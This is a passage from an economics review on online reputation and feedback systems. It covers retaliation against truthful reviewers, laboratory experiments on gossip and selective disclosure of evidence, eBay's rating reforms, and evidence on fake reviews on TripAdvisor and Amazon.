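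In April 2026, Goel pleaded guilty to wire fraud and Raheja to obstruction of justice. According to the same office's *Two Cousins Plead Guilty to Federal Crimes* (2026), they had posted bogus negative reviews of guests who criticised their listings and used fake host accounts to post good reviews of their own properties. They had also taken down badly reviewed listings and reposted them under new identifiers. Abel (2026) reported in *Jail time for Airbnb scammer* that a court sentenced Goel in August to a year and a day in prison and a $15,000 fine.

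The case shows that some people do carry out the kind of threat the model assumes, and on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that extortion by itself destroys cooperation, because the cousins were also erasing their own bad records, as Pei's traders do, and faking good ones. Most of the false reviews of guests seem to have been punishment for true complaints.

Barron and Guo conclude that Airbnb should investigate hosts as well as guests, and give more weight to a bad review by a host when there is evidence that the host provided what the guest booked. Rules against threats are harder to enforce. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, forbids buyers to use bad reviews to force refunds, but can do little about threats made outside its messaging system.

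### Retaliation against people who tell the truth

The Airbnb guests faced the opposite problem to Ann's. They had true complaints, and the hosts could punish them for complaining. Sellers on eBay punished buyers for complaining when both sides could rate each other, and a seller can also refuse to serve a customer who complains. Jurca and Faltings give the example of a pizza company that sometimes delivers late on purpose to save money. By threatening to refuse service to customers who complain, it can suppress some complaints, but this makes at most 10 percent of the recorded reports false.

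Keeping reports secret doesn't protect Bob if Ann can work out from what happens next that he complained. Suppose a guild inspects her goods after every complaint and at no other time. She can then threaten to punish Bob whenever an inspector arrives. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) suggest weakening the link between reports and responses, which makes such threats less effective. For example, the guild could also inspect three in ten of the sellers about whom nobody has complained. Bob would then risk punishment even if he kept quiet, so he would have less to gain from silence. Ann would have to punish some customers who had kept quiet to carry out her threat. But the guild would have to spend time inspecting sellers who have done nothing wrong.

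A website might instead keep both partners' feedback hidden until each has submitted it, so that neither can answer a bad review with another. But Ann could then block a complaint she expects by never submitting her own feedback, as *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) points out.

Protecting accusers from retaliation can also make it safe to accuse someone falsely. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, consider a rule that makes accusations public only if two people accuse the same person. Because a lone accuser no longer has to fear retaliation, the rule leads to fewer missing reports but more false ones.

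Some fear of retaliation can make reports more informative. In Pei and Strulovici's model, accusers suffer retaliation if the accused escapes conviction, so they want others to come forward too. If Ann tends to cheat either all her customers or none, a real victim can expect support from the others, while a liar can't. Fear of retaliation then deters liars more than victims. If she tends to cheat one customer at a time, a real victim expects no support, and the same fear makes reports less informative.

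These difficulties are smaller when informants hold proof, because they can't make up an accusation, but they may still prefer to keep quiet. Kapon (2023), in *Persuasion in Evidentiary Mechanisms*, considers two members of a cartel who could each give a regulator evidence in return for lenient treatment. Each would rather the other stayed silent, but would want to inform if the other informed. If each expects the other to stay silent, both may keep quiet. Simultaneous announcements by Ann and Bob had the same weakness.

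Kapon's regulator already has some evidence and can encourage the two members to inform by choosing whom to tell about it. It might privately tell one member when the evidence is so strong that this member should inform whatever the other does. The other member hears nothing but knows that the regulator may have done this, so relying on silence becomes riskier. Kapon proves that adding a private disclosure like this can work better than public announcements alone. This remains true if the members can talk to each other, because a member who plans to inform would still like the other to keep quiet, so neither should believe the other's promise of silence.

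The regulator is therefore in a better position than Carol, who had no evidence against Ann until Bob chose to show her some. However, Kapon's informants are accomplices who fear punishment. An innocent victim has no penalty to escape, so the regulator's evidence would not put the same pressure on Bob to come forward.

### How common extortion is

Threats to lie do the most damage when many reporters would carry them out and nobody checks the reporters' own conduct. Published reviews alone aren't enough to establish how many would, because when extortion succeeds, Ann pays and Bob posts the good review he promised. A count of false complaints would include only the threats that failed.

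Looking at what buyers get in return for good reviews would be more informative. A marketplace could take orders for which it has independent proof that the seller delivered what was promised and the buyer paid in full, and measure how often sellers gave refunds anyway. It could then stop publishing reviews from a randomly chosen group of buyers and tell sellers who those buyers are. If sellers had been giving refunds to avoid false reviews, that group should get fewer refunds on the proven orders. The group might also get fewer refunds on orders that really went wrong, because honest buyers could no longer threaten a bad review either. The marketplace would need to compare the two effects before deciding how much weight to give unproved complaints.

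## Do people report honestly and read silence correctly? Laboratory evidence

All three views assume that traders lie or keep quiet whenever it benefits them, and that listeners draw the right conclusion from a report or the lack of one. Both assumptions are hard to check in a real market, because outsiders rarely know what happened between two traders. In a laboratory, the experimenter sees every deal and can compare it with what the participants say about it.

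### Reports from people with nothing to gain by lying

*Will Any Gossip Do?* (Fonseca and Peters, 2017) came close to recreating the market where claims without proof should be enough. Its 288 participants played in networks of 12. In each of 15 rounds, an investor received 10 units of money and could send any part of it to an agent. The experimenters multiplied the amount sent by three or six, depending on the agent's type, and the agent chose how much to return. Economists call this a trust game. The investor is like a buyer who pays first, so only the agent can gain by cheating.

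After each round, the investor reported in a message how much they had sent, what type the agent was and how much came back. They could enter any figures. In the gossip version, the message went to the investor who would meet that agent next. In another version, the next investor got an accurate summary from the computer instead, and in a third, investors learned nothing about their agents' past conduct. Participants had no names or labels, so investors could not earn better treatment through their reports.

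About 20 percent of the messages contained at least one false statement. False entries were roughly three times as common when investors wrote to each other as when they wrote to the experimenter, so carelessness doesn't explain most of them. Of the investors who admitted lying, 53 percent said they had made bad agents look worse to punish them. The messages fit this explanation. When an agent returned a tenth or less of what they had received, 31 percent of messages made the agent's behavior look worse than it was, compared with 10 to 15 percent for other agents.

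Ali and Miller's buyers tell the truth when they have no reason to lie. These investors had no financial reason to lie either, but many lied to get revenge. But the lies did little damage. Agents returned about twice as large a share of the money when investors could exchange messages as when they couldn't, and Fonseca and Peters found no sign that accurate histories made agents any more generous. By the last five rounds, investors also sent more money with either messages or accurate histories than with neither.

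This is good evidence for the third view, with some limits. Investors responded to an agent's reported conduct about two and a half times as strongly when the computer supplied the report. Agents in the gossip version could therefore have got away with returning less, and might have worked this out in a longer game. Each version had only six networks, too few to rule out a modest difference between the versions. The computer also sent its histories automatically, so the experiment compares voluntary, unverified claims with forced disclosure, not with proof that a victim can withhold.

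Accuracy did matter once messages were unreliable enough. In a fourth version, each message had a 50 percent chance of describing the wrong agent, and participants knew this. The correlation between what investors had sent and what the messages said fell from 0.80 to 0.35. After the first few rounds, investors sent about as little as they did without messages. But agents still returned more than they did when nobody could report on them.

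### Reports to rivals

Ali and Miller warned that competitors may not report honestly. Peters and Fonseca (2020) tested this in a similar trust game with 320 participants. They divided investors into red and blue teams. In half the groups, each member of the team that earned more won a bonus of 5 Australian dollars, so an investor could gain by misleading someone on the other team.

| Groups | False messages to own team | False messages to other team |
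|---|---|---|
| No competition | 21% | 19% |
| Teams compete for a bonus | 20% | 43% |

Lying to rivals doubled, as the theory would predict, though more than half of the messages to rivals were still true. Investors partly adjusted for this lying. Without competition, the next investor sent about 5.2 more tokens out of 10 when told that an agent had returned half of the money than when told that the agent had returned nothing. In the competing groups, the difference was 3.4 tokens if the message came from a teammate and 1.7 if it came from a rival.

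The agents returned 34 percent of the money in the competing groups and 37 percent in the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. The agents didn't know that the investors were competing and never saw the messages, so Peters and Fonseca go too far when they conclude that people who are the subject of gossip aren't sensitive to how many lies it contains. The result shows that agents behave well when they expect others to believe the gossip about them, but not how they would behave in a market where everyone knows that competitors lie about each other.

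Peters and Fonseca distinguish lies that exaggerate the truth, such as describing a bad agent as even worse, from lies that reverse it. In the groups without competition, the next investor's trust matched the agent's real conduct even more closely after exaggerations than after truthful reports, but after reversals it was unrelated to that conduct. A website that only lets buyers choose between "good" and "bad" would record many of the exaggerations as accurate reports. It would not help with reversals, which became more common between rivals. Even without competition, investors were more likely to make a fair agent look bad than to make the agent look better than they were, so some innocent agents suffered from reports that earned the liar nothing.

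### Whether people bother to report

Investors in both experiments had to send a message, so they could lie but not stay silent. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) made reporting optional in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*. Their 216 participants played in groups of four. Each had 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and split equally among the group. Contributors got back only half a point for each point they gave, so everyone was tempted to give nothing and still take a share of what the others gave.

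Participants changed groups every round. In the gossip game, they could write a note about one of their partners to the people that partner would meet next. In a third game, those people could also vote, before playing, to exclude someone for one round. Everyone played six rounds of each game, and the order of the games varied between sessions.

| Game | Average contribution over six rounds, out of 60 | Trend over the rounds |
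|---|---|---|
| No notes | 17.5 | Falling |
| Notes | 29.8 | Falling |
| Notes and exclusion | 42.9 | Rising |

Participants wrote notes on 85 percent of their opportunities in the gossip game and 82 percent in the game with exclusion. The less a participant gave compared with the rest of the group, the more notes the others wrote about them. Most of these reporters took the trouble to write when they could have done nothing, so they were not indifferent in the way that Ali and Miller assume.

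Notes alone did not stop contributions from falling, probably because the recipients had no way to punish only the offender. If they gave less to protect themselves from one selfish partner, they also hurt the other two. Exclusion solved this, though it reduced earnings at first because a group of three earned less from its fund. By the fifth round, individuals earned more in the exclusion game than in either of the other two games.

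Exclusion lasted one round, so this was temporary ostracism, and most offenders seem to have learned from it. Excluded participants gave 2.9 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it, while the others gave 0.3 more over the same period. Some of that gap would have appeared anyway, because people who start by giving little have more room to increase. Forgiveness has a different use in Ali and Miller's model, where it gives the victim something to lose by cheating the next partner. Feinberg and colleagues didn't test that, because no two participants were in the same group more than once within a game. A note about a partner therefore never went to the group its writer was about to join, and the writer lost nothing in the next round by telling the truth.

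Reporting was also free for these participants, whereas a real customer has to give up some time. In an experimental market, Gazzale and Khopkar (2011), in *Remain silent and ye shall suffer*, made buyers pay to leave feedback. Buyers still left enough of it, especially negative feedback, to keep sellers fairly honest. This weakens the objection that a five-minute form would silence Bob, but doesn't remove it. In a 2016 trust game by Abraham and colleagues, which Fonseca and Peters describe, players shared reports less often when they had to pay to do so, and the reports did less good. A charge can discourage many people from reporting and still leave enough reports to deter cheating.

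Gazzale and Khopkar also tried to encourage reporting by letting sellers see how often each buyer had left feedback. A buyer who reported regularly should then get better service. The histories did not improve the market, and among experienced participants they made sellers, if anything, less trustworthy. Sellers used them to find buyers who rarely complained, and shipped to those buyers less often. In the second view, showing that a trader has kept silent is a way to put pressure on that trader, but here it also made silent buyers easier to cheat.

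### What people infer from silence

Public meetings and dated records help only if Carol assumes the worst when Bob shows her nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a game in which a sender chooses whether to reveal private information and a receiver responds. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes. Senders correctly guessed, on average, how receivers would respond, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more.

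Unravelling therefore stops early because, unlike in Grossman's example, a seller with few apples can leave the box unlabelled and still find buyers who pay too much for it.

People also have difficulty with partial silence. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, compares senders who can disclose one attribute with senders who can disclose two. Those who could disclose two revealed more of their bad news because they expected that revealing only one attribute would make receivers suspicious about the other. But receivers became no more suspicious, so the senders were more honest than they needed to be.

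Ann and Bob's example illustrates how much this matters for a public list of meetings. Suppose a share s of the Carols overlook a missing report and trade with Bob as usual, while the rest refuse to make any effort for him. At an effort of 1.25, Bob gets 2 by showing his proof and 2.81 × s by hiding it and cheating, so he will hide it only if s is above about 71 percent. At an effort of 2, the most that forced disclosure can support, cheating a trusting Carol brings him 6, so he will hide his proof if more than a third of the Carols are trusting. A public list can therefore work with many trusting traders when the stakes are modest, but the more trade it has to support, the more traders need to read silence correctly.

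Unlike Bob, the senders in these two experiments were hiding bad news about themselves. The experiments are therefore a better guide to cheats who delete their own bad reviews, as in Pei's model, than to victims who protect a cheat.

### Choosing which evidence to show

A trader with many past deals can hide the bad ones without staying silent, by reporting only good ones. If Carol asks for three references, Bob can pick his three happiest customers. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) measured how people make this kind of choice in an experiment with 414 students in New York.

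An urn was either red or yellow with equal probability. The sender knew its colour and saw a number of balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. Balls marked A made up 45 percent of the red urn and 10 percent of the yellow one, and the shares for D were reversed. The sender could show the receiver some of the drawn balls but could not change the letters. The receiver then stated how likely it was that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this figure was, whatever the urn's true colour, and receivers did best by being accurate. Everyone played 30 rounds and saw the full facts after each one.

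Senders could show one ball or three, depending on the version. The total number of balls ranged from the number they could show up to 50, and the receiver always knew it. The table covers the versions with one ball to show. The first two columns of percentages are calculated from the contents of the urns, assuming senders always show their best ball. In the grades, an A counts as 4, and a D or no ball at all counts as 1.

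| Balls drawn | Chance that a yellow urn yields an A | Chance that the urn is red if the sender shows an A | Average grade in theory | Average grade shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 82% | 2.57 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| 50 | Over 99% | 50% | 4.00 | 3.61 |

When senders had one ball and could only show it or hide it, they showed it 66 percent of the time. In theory, the figure should have been at least 78 percent, even if everyone with a D hid it. Farina and colleagues call this hiding concealment. With ten or more balls to choose from, senders almost always showed something, usually something flattering, which the paper calls selection. Selection is harder for Carol to deal with because nothing is visibly missing.

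Giving the sender more balls to choose from can also make the evidence more useful, up to a point. Suppose the receiver sees three As. If the sender drew ten balls, a red urn would yield at least three As about 90 percent of the time and a yellow one only 7 percent, so the urn is almost certainly red. If the sender drew 50, even a yellow urn would yield three As 89 percent of the time, so the receiver learns very little. Likewise, three satisfied customers are a much better sign if a merchant has had ten customers than if he has had fifty. Farina and colleagues calculate that when the sender shows three balls, the correlation between the truth and a rational receiver's answer should rise from 0.70 to 0.85 as the number drawn goes from 3 to 10, then drop to 0.24 at 50.

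The receivers understood the principle, since they gave lower answers to the same balls when the sender had more to choose from. But their answers were still too high in every version. Their errors were about the same size whether senders hid evidence or selected it, but selection did more damage overall because it happened much more often. These results come from the last 15 rounds, so half a session of complete feedback had not eliminated these errors. A receiver learns little from one round because even a yellow urn sometimes yields an A by chance, and real traders would get worse feedback.

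A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to mislead anyone with true evidence. This made the messages more informative than the theory predicts, especially when there were 50 balls. Requiring senders to fill every space may not help. The rule changes almost nothing when there are many balls to choose from, because senders already fill the spaces, and it can remove information when there are few, because these senders' silence is a sign of a yellow urn.

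Farina and colleagues find it puzzling that senders in experiments typically reveal less than theory predicts when they have verifiable evidence, but more than it predicts in cheap talk, where receivers also trust them too much. Cai and Wang explained the cheap-talk pattern in 2006 by an aversion to lying. Unravelling predicts that senders with verifiable evidence reveal everything, so any departure counts as too little, while cheap talk between people with opposed interests should convey next to nothing, so almost any honesty counts as too much. Because these predictions differ, the results don't show that people are more open when they can't prove anything. They do suggest that the gap between claims and proof is narrower in practice than in theory.

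Carol still does not know how many deals Bob has had. Farina and colleagues designed their experiment so that receivers knew the exact number of balls, which meant that mistaken guesses about the number could not explain the results. But a trader who meets others in private can hide how many deals they have had.

### The experiment that would put someone in Bob's place

According to the first view, a victim hides proof in order to cheat the next partner. None of these experiments tests that central prediction, because none gives a victim both the chance to conceal proof and a reason to cheat. The investors in the trust games could not cheat anyone. Feinberg and colleagues' participants could, but their notes went to other groups. The senders with balls and urns had not been cheated.

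A test could follow Ali and Miller's example closely. Participants would play in groups of three. In each round, each pair would have a one in ten chance of meeting, and at most one pair would meet. After each round, the game would continue with a probability of 10/11, so any two players could expect one more meeting on average, which reproduces the case where λ = r. To keep meetings private, players who weren't meeting anyone would see the same screen whether or not the other two were trading.

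When two players met, each could first show the other all, some or none of their certified records of earlier deals. They would then agree on an effort of 1 or 1.25, and each would privately decide whether to deliver it. The payoffs would be the same as for Ann, Bob and Carol. The most important case is when Ann has cheated Bob and he then meets Carol, who shows him no record of Ann cheating.

Bob might hide his proof for other reasons, such as embarrassment or lack of interest, so the experiment would need a second version in which the computer makes him deliver whatever he has agreed with Carol. She would then have no reason to trade less with him after hearing about Ann, and he would gain nothing by hiding his proof. If the first view is right, victims should show their proof much less often in the version where they are free to cheat. Ann may rarely cheat, so the experimenter could ask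 all players in advance what they would show and do if she did.

Two more versions would test the other views. In one, the computer would announce every meeting but not what happened at it, which should lead players to show their records again if Carol reads silence correctly. In the other, players would type their accusations instead of showing records, and comparing the results with those of the original version would show whether proof adds anything.

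The result is hard to predict from how people have behaved so far. Investors lied to punish bad agents, and buyers paid to leave negative feedback, so some victims may well give up the extra 0.81 they would gain by hiding their proof in order to see Ann shunned. If enough of them did, Ann would have more to fear than the theory allows, and permanent ostracism could support larger trades than bilateral enforcement. On the other hand, a small team bonus was enough to double the number of lies between rivals. The experimenter could raise the stakes to measure how strong the wish to punish is. At an effort of 2, Bob would lose 4 instead of 0.81 by telling Carol the truth.

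## Are reports missing or false? Evidence from online marketplaces

Asking for proof does little to reduce missing reports, because victims can withhold their proof, but it does much more to reduce false ones. The benefit to a marketplace therefore depends on which problem is more common.

Researchers who study real marketplaces can't inspect what sellers deliver, so they rely on indirect evidence. They compare buyers' public reviews with their private feedback to the company, ratings before and after a rule change, or reviews on a site where anyone can post with those on a site that requires a booking.

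### How many unhappy buyers keep quiet

After each sale on eBay in the mid-2000s, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) examined 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. About 70 percent of buyers and sellers left a rating, and nearly all the ratings were good. In another of their samples, 67 percent of the users who had received ratings had a perfect record.

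eBay's sellers probably let buyers down more often than such records show. Dellarocas and Wood (2008) assumed that ratings are truthful, and used the pattern of who rated and who stayed silent to infer how the silent buyers felt. They estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21 percent of transactions. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), who had access to eBay's internal records, found that only 0.39 percent of feedback was negative, while a much larger share of buyers complained to customer service. Those buyers had already taken the trouble to complain, so laziness can't fully explain why they didn't also complain in public. But complaining to customer service may get them a refund, while leaving a bad rating doesn't.

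Buyers can also stay silent because they have little to report. Stahl, Klein and Hui, in *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets*, propose that buyers rate a seller only if they have learned enough about the seller, and find that eBay's records fit two predictions of this model. A buyer learns almost nothing from a smooth purchase from a seller with thousands of good ratings. By that logic, a buyer cheated by such a seller would learn much more and should be more likely to leave a rating. Yet Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, note that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, so unhappy buyers must have some other reason for staying quiet.

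Nosko and Tadelis suggested treating missing ratings as information. They divided a seller's positive ratings by the seller's total sales instead of by the number of ratings. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but one has made 120 sales and the other 180. Both score 99 percent on the usual measure, but the first scores 82.5 percent on the new one and the second 55 percent. In an experiment, eBay showed some buyers more of the sellers who did well on the new measure, and those buyers were more likely to return to the site.

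This applies the unravelling argument in practice. eBay knows about every sale, so it can treat a missing report as mildly bad news, as Carol could if she had a public list of meetings. Shoppers who saw only the ratings could not do this.

### How sellers kept buyers quiet

Under eBay's original rules, a rating appeared on the site as soon as a trader submitted it, so a seller who got a bad rating could give the buyer one in return. Bolton and colleagues' data strongly suggest that sellers did this. The table covers deals in which both partners left a rating. "Problematic" means negative, neutral or later withdrawn.

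| Ratings left | Number of deals |
|---|---|
| Both positive | 451,227 |
| Both problematic | 4,924 |
| Only the buyer's was problematic | 3,239 |
| Only the seller's was problematic | 357 |

Sellers left a problematic rating in 60 percent of the deals in which the buyer left one. A failed deal might annoy both partners, so this alone doesn't prove retaliation. The order and timing of the ratings are stronger evidence. In over 85 percent of the deals with two problematic ratings, the seller posted second. Sellers typically took about three days to respond to a positive rating but less than a day to answer a negative rating with one of their own. When only the buyer complained, the buyer had usually waited until the seller had left a positive rating.

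Bolton and colleagues also measured how closely the two ratings agreed, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller rated second. The order should have made little difference if the ratings agreed only because bad deals left both sides unhappy.

Retaliation also gave sellers something to bargain with. From 2004, a buyer and seller could agree to withdraw their ratings of each other, so a seller who had answered a complaint with a bad rating could offer to remove it if the buyer removed the complaint. Unlike the traders in Pei's model, who can erase their bad signals without anyone's permission, eBay's sellers needed the victim's consent, and a retaliatory rating made the victim more likely to give it.

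Buyers had good reason to care about their own ratings. About 65 percent of traders in one of Bolton and colleagues' samples had both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score. A trader who got a bad rating as a buyer could therefore lose a later sale.

Missing and false reports are hard to separate here, because the threat of a false report kept buyers from making true ones. The Airbnb hosts who wrote bogus reviews of their critics used the same threat. Requiring proof of complaints might have helped in such cases, even though the problem was that buyers stayed silent. If eBay had published a seller's complaint only when the buyer had failed to pay or broken some other rule, an honest buyer would have had less to fear.

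### What buyers reported once sellers could not answer

eBay chose to protect buyers in a different way. In spring 2007, it let them add scores of one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, delivery time and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten buyers had left scores, so they couldn't tell who had marked them down. The old public ratings continued alongside.

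A buyer could now praise a seller in public and criticise the same seller anonymously. About 15 percent of buyers whose anonymous scores averaged one star left a positive public rating, as did 30 percent of those who gave two stars. Buyers had reason to be careful, because sellers retaliated against 46.8 percent of those who gave one star anonymously and a negative rating in public, but against only 0.4 percent of those who gave one star anonymously and a positive rating in public.

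These percentages make the problem look larger than it was. Fewer than 2 percent of the anonymous scores averaged one or two stars, so buyers who left public praise but a bad anonymous score made up well under 1 percent of everyone who left scores. These figures exclude buyers who left no feedback.

In May 2008, eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 users for three years around this change. The anonymous scores had always protected buyers, and their rules did not change in 2008, so Klein and colleagues could use them to measure how sellers behaved when public complaints became safe.

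The average anonymous score rose from 4.706 stars to 4.764, enough to take a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th because most scores lay close together. Sellers who had scored below the median improved by 0.090 stars and those above it by 0.032. The rate at which sellers left the site didn't change, so most of the improvement probably came from sellers who stayed and behaved better. They could often do so with little effort. In a sample of 470 negative comments from before the change, 43 percent concerned poor communication and 11.5 percent slow shipping, though 38 percent were about goods that never arrived.

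Klein and colleagues had no similar market without the rule change for comparison, so other events in 2008 may have contributed. They checked several, including changes to eBay's search pages, discounts for large sellers and the state of the economy, and judged them unlikely causes. The scores had also been flat before May 2008, which counts against a general drift towards more generous ratings.

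Public complaints improved sellers' behaviour even though buyers could already complain anonymously. The anonymous scores were averages over the previous 12 months, so a seller could let a few people down without lowering the score much. Public ratings showed how a seller had treated the latest customers and came with comments.

The public ratings give a rough idea of how many complaints fear had suppressed. When the rule changed, the share of positive ratings fell by about 0.73 percentage points among users who mostly sold, and then began to recover. It barely changed among users who mostly bought. Klein and colleagues attribute the drop to some sellers who had not expected the change and had kept treating buyers badly, and whose buyers could now complain safely.

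In Bolton and colleagues' American sample, 1.4 percent of buyers' ratings had been problematic. If the two samples are comparable, adding 0.73 points brings the total to about 2.1 percent, which means that retaliation had kept buyers from making about a third of the complaints. The true share may be higher, because eBay announced the change in January and some sellers probably improved before it took effect.

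Even so, a rise of less than one percentage point is far smaller than Dellarocas and Wood's estimate that 21 percent of purchases left the buyer dissatisfied. Many of those buyers were only mildly unhappy, and some would not have complained under any rules. Nosko and Tadelis also found the gap between complaints and negative ratings when sellers could no longer retaliate with bad ratings. Fear of a bad rating was therefore only one reason buyers stayed silent on eBay, and probably not the main one.

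People may also soften their reports out of kindness or to avoid awkwardness. Fradkin and colleagues reported in 2017 that 20 percent of the Airbnb guests who privately said they would not recommend a host still publicly rated that host favourably.

### Hiding ratings until both partners have submitted them

Before settling on anonymous scores, eBay considered hiding both partners' ratings until both had submitted one or a deadline had passed. Bolton and colleagues looked at two sites that already hid ratings this way.

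RentACoder, a marketplace where customers hired programmers, switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two partners' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, so they had stopped copying or punishing each other. But the average rating didn't change significantly, which suggests that the old system had not been hiding many complaints.

The other was MercadoLivre, an eBay-owned marketplace in Brazil. Buyers there left problematic ratings 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent on eBay's American site. This difference is harder to interpret, because Brazil's postal service, payment methods and rating customs may have differed too.

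The best field evidence on this design comes from an Airbnb experiment described in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021). Some users saw their partner's review as soon as it was ready, while others had to wait until both reviews were in. Hiding the reviews reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. People also wrote more reviews, probably because they were curious about what the other person had written or wanted others to see their own review. But the lower ratings did not noticeably help guests avoid worse hosts.

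Bolton and colleagues compared the designs in a laboratory, where they could measure quality directly. The 192 participants took turns as buyers and sellers for 60 rounds. Buyers bid for an item, the winner's payment went to the seller automatically, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100 percent. Leaving a rating cost a small amount. One version copied eBay's open ratings, another hid both ratings until both partners had decided whether to leave one, and a third added an anonymous score for sellers to the open ratings.

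| | Open ratings | Hidden ratings | Open ratings plus anonymous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a public score of 10 | About 50% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Increase in the total gains from trade | Baseline | 16% | 27% |

Under both alternatives, buyers more often gave sellers lower ratings for middling quality, so a good score predicted more accurately what the next buyer would get. Only the 27 percent increase in the gains from trade is statistically significant.

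Hiding ratings reduced the number of reports here but increased it at Airbnb, perhaps because Airbnb's users had a written review to be curious about, while the participants had only a rating.

A marketplace can also lose true reports of good deals when it removes the chance to respond. Many eBay sellers promised buyers a good rating in return for one, which led buyers to report successful sales. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers left ratings, a small survey of sellers suggested that buyers rated about 41 percent of purchases, roughly half the rate on eBay. Missing ratings are then harder to interpret, because more of them are from satisfied customers.

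### Did secure payment remove the need to rate buyers?

Ali and Miller use eBay to illustrate their result about buyers who pay first. In their account, buyers and sellers originally acted at the same time, so either could cheat, and the two-way ratings meant to control both failed to produce reliable reports. Payment through PayPal then took away the buyer's chance to cheat. eBay no longer needed to rate buyers, so it could rely on one-way ratings of sellers.

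This fits Ali and Miller's theory well, but the eBay data don't test it. They cite a study by Bolton and colleagues, whose 2012 version says that buyers already paid before the seller shipped the goods. A seller whose buyer didn't pay lost some time and probably a fee, but still had the item. Bolton and colleagues therefore considered cheating by buyers a minor problem even under two-way ratings. The order of payment and shipping didn't change with the reforms of 2007 and 2008, so it can't explain what happened after them. eBay's stated reason for the 2008 change was that buyers were afraid to leave honest ratings.

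Buyers could also cheat, even though they paid first. Sellers told Bolton and colleagues about buyers who made unfounded complaints, threatened bad ratings, or asked their credit card company to take the money back two months later.

The laboratory experiment comes closer to a test because buyers' payments were automatic, so buyers could not cheat in any version. Open ratings were still less informative than the alternatives, since sellers could punish buyers who criticised them. Buyers' reports are therefore not necessarily honest even when only the seller can cheat.

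This doesn't contradict Ali and Miller's theorem, which assumes that buyers are treated the same whatever they report. Two-way ratings violated this assumption, and eBay's reforms came closer to meeting it. The theorem also doesn't hold when the same people buy and sell, as most of eBay's traders did. The eBay evidence supports the idea that people report more honestly when their reports can't hurt them, but we can't infer much from it about PayPal.

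A proper test would need places where secure payment became available at different times while the rating rules stayed the same. If Ali and Miller are right about eBay, buyers' reports should have become more accurate in each place soon after secure payment became available there.

### Reviews by people who never bought anything

None of these reforms addressed reports by strangers, because eBay had already barred them. When eBay introduced ratings in 1996, any user could rate any other, whether or not they had traded. Since February 2000, only the buyer and seller in a particular deal have been able to rate each other, so eBay's records prove that a deal took place, but not how it went. This rule was in place throughout the years when buyers were keeping quiet about bad deals, so it didn't solve that problem.

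Other sites ask for no such proof. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same American hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. Guests on the two sites may have different tastes, so a difference in ratings alone would prove little. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap was larger for hotels with more to gain from cheating.

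Independent hotels with small owners have more to gain from fake reviews than large chains do, because a chain risks its whole brand if it is caught. These independent hotels had unusually many five-star reviews on TripAdvisor compared with Expedia, and their neighbours had unusually many bad ones. The researchers estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimated that a hotel next door to such an independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had about 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, so each effect was around 5 percent of the total.

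The method can't identify individual fake reviews, and it misses any that all kinds of hotels post equally often. But its results depend on who stands to gain, as the theory of cheap talk predicts. A rival hotel is in the same position as Bob when he and Ann sell competing goods.

People other than rivals also post false reports. In *Reviews Without a Purchase*, Anderson and Simester (2014) studied a clothing company that sold its own brand and could match reviewers with their orders. About 5 percent of the reviews came from customers with no record of buying the item, and these reviews were about twice as likely as the others to give the lowest rating. Some of these customers may have received the item as a gift or ordered it under another name. But the reviews without a recorded purchase also contained more of the wording that psychologists associate with deception.

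Most of these reviewers were loyal customers who had bought many other things from the company. Anderson and Simester suggest that some saw themselves as unofficial managers of the brand and wanted to correct the company, for instance when they disliked how a product looked. They had no obvious financial reason to post, like the investors in Fonseca and Peters's experiment who exaggerated to punish bad agents. A marketplace that relies on buyers having nothing to gain by lying should expect some false reports of this kind.

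### Buyers who get their money back

Requiring a purchase makes a false report more expensive, but a seller can cover the cost. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers looked for reviewers in private Facebook groups. Reviewers bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review, and then got their money back from the seller outside Amazon. Because the order was real, Amazon could mark the review as a verified purchase.

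Ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews. After the sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many of the new customers felt misled. Amazon deleted many of the purchased reviews, but on average only after more than 100 days, when the seller had already gained much of the benefit.

In these cases, the proof correctly showed that the buyer had paid Amazon, but readers also needed to know whether the buyer had later been reimbursed and whether the praise was sincere. The receipts in Barron and Guo's model have the same weakness.

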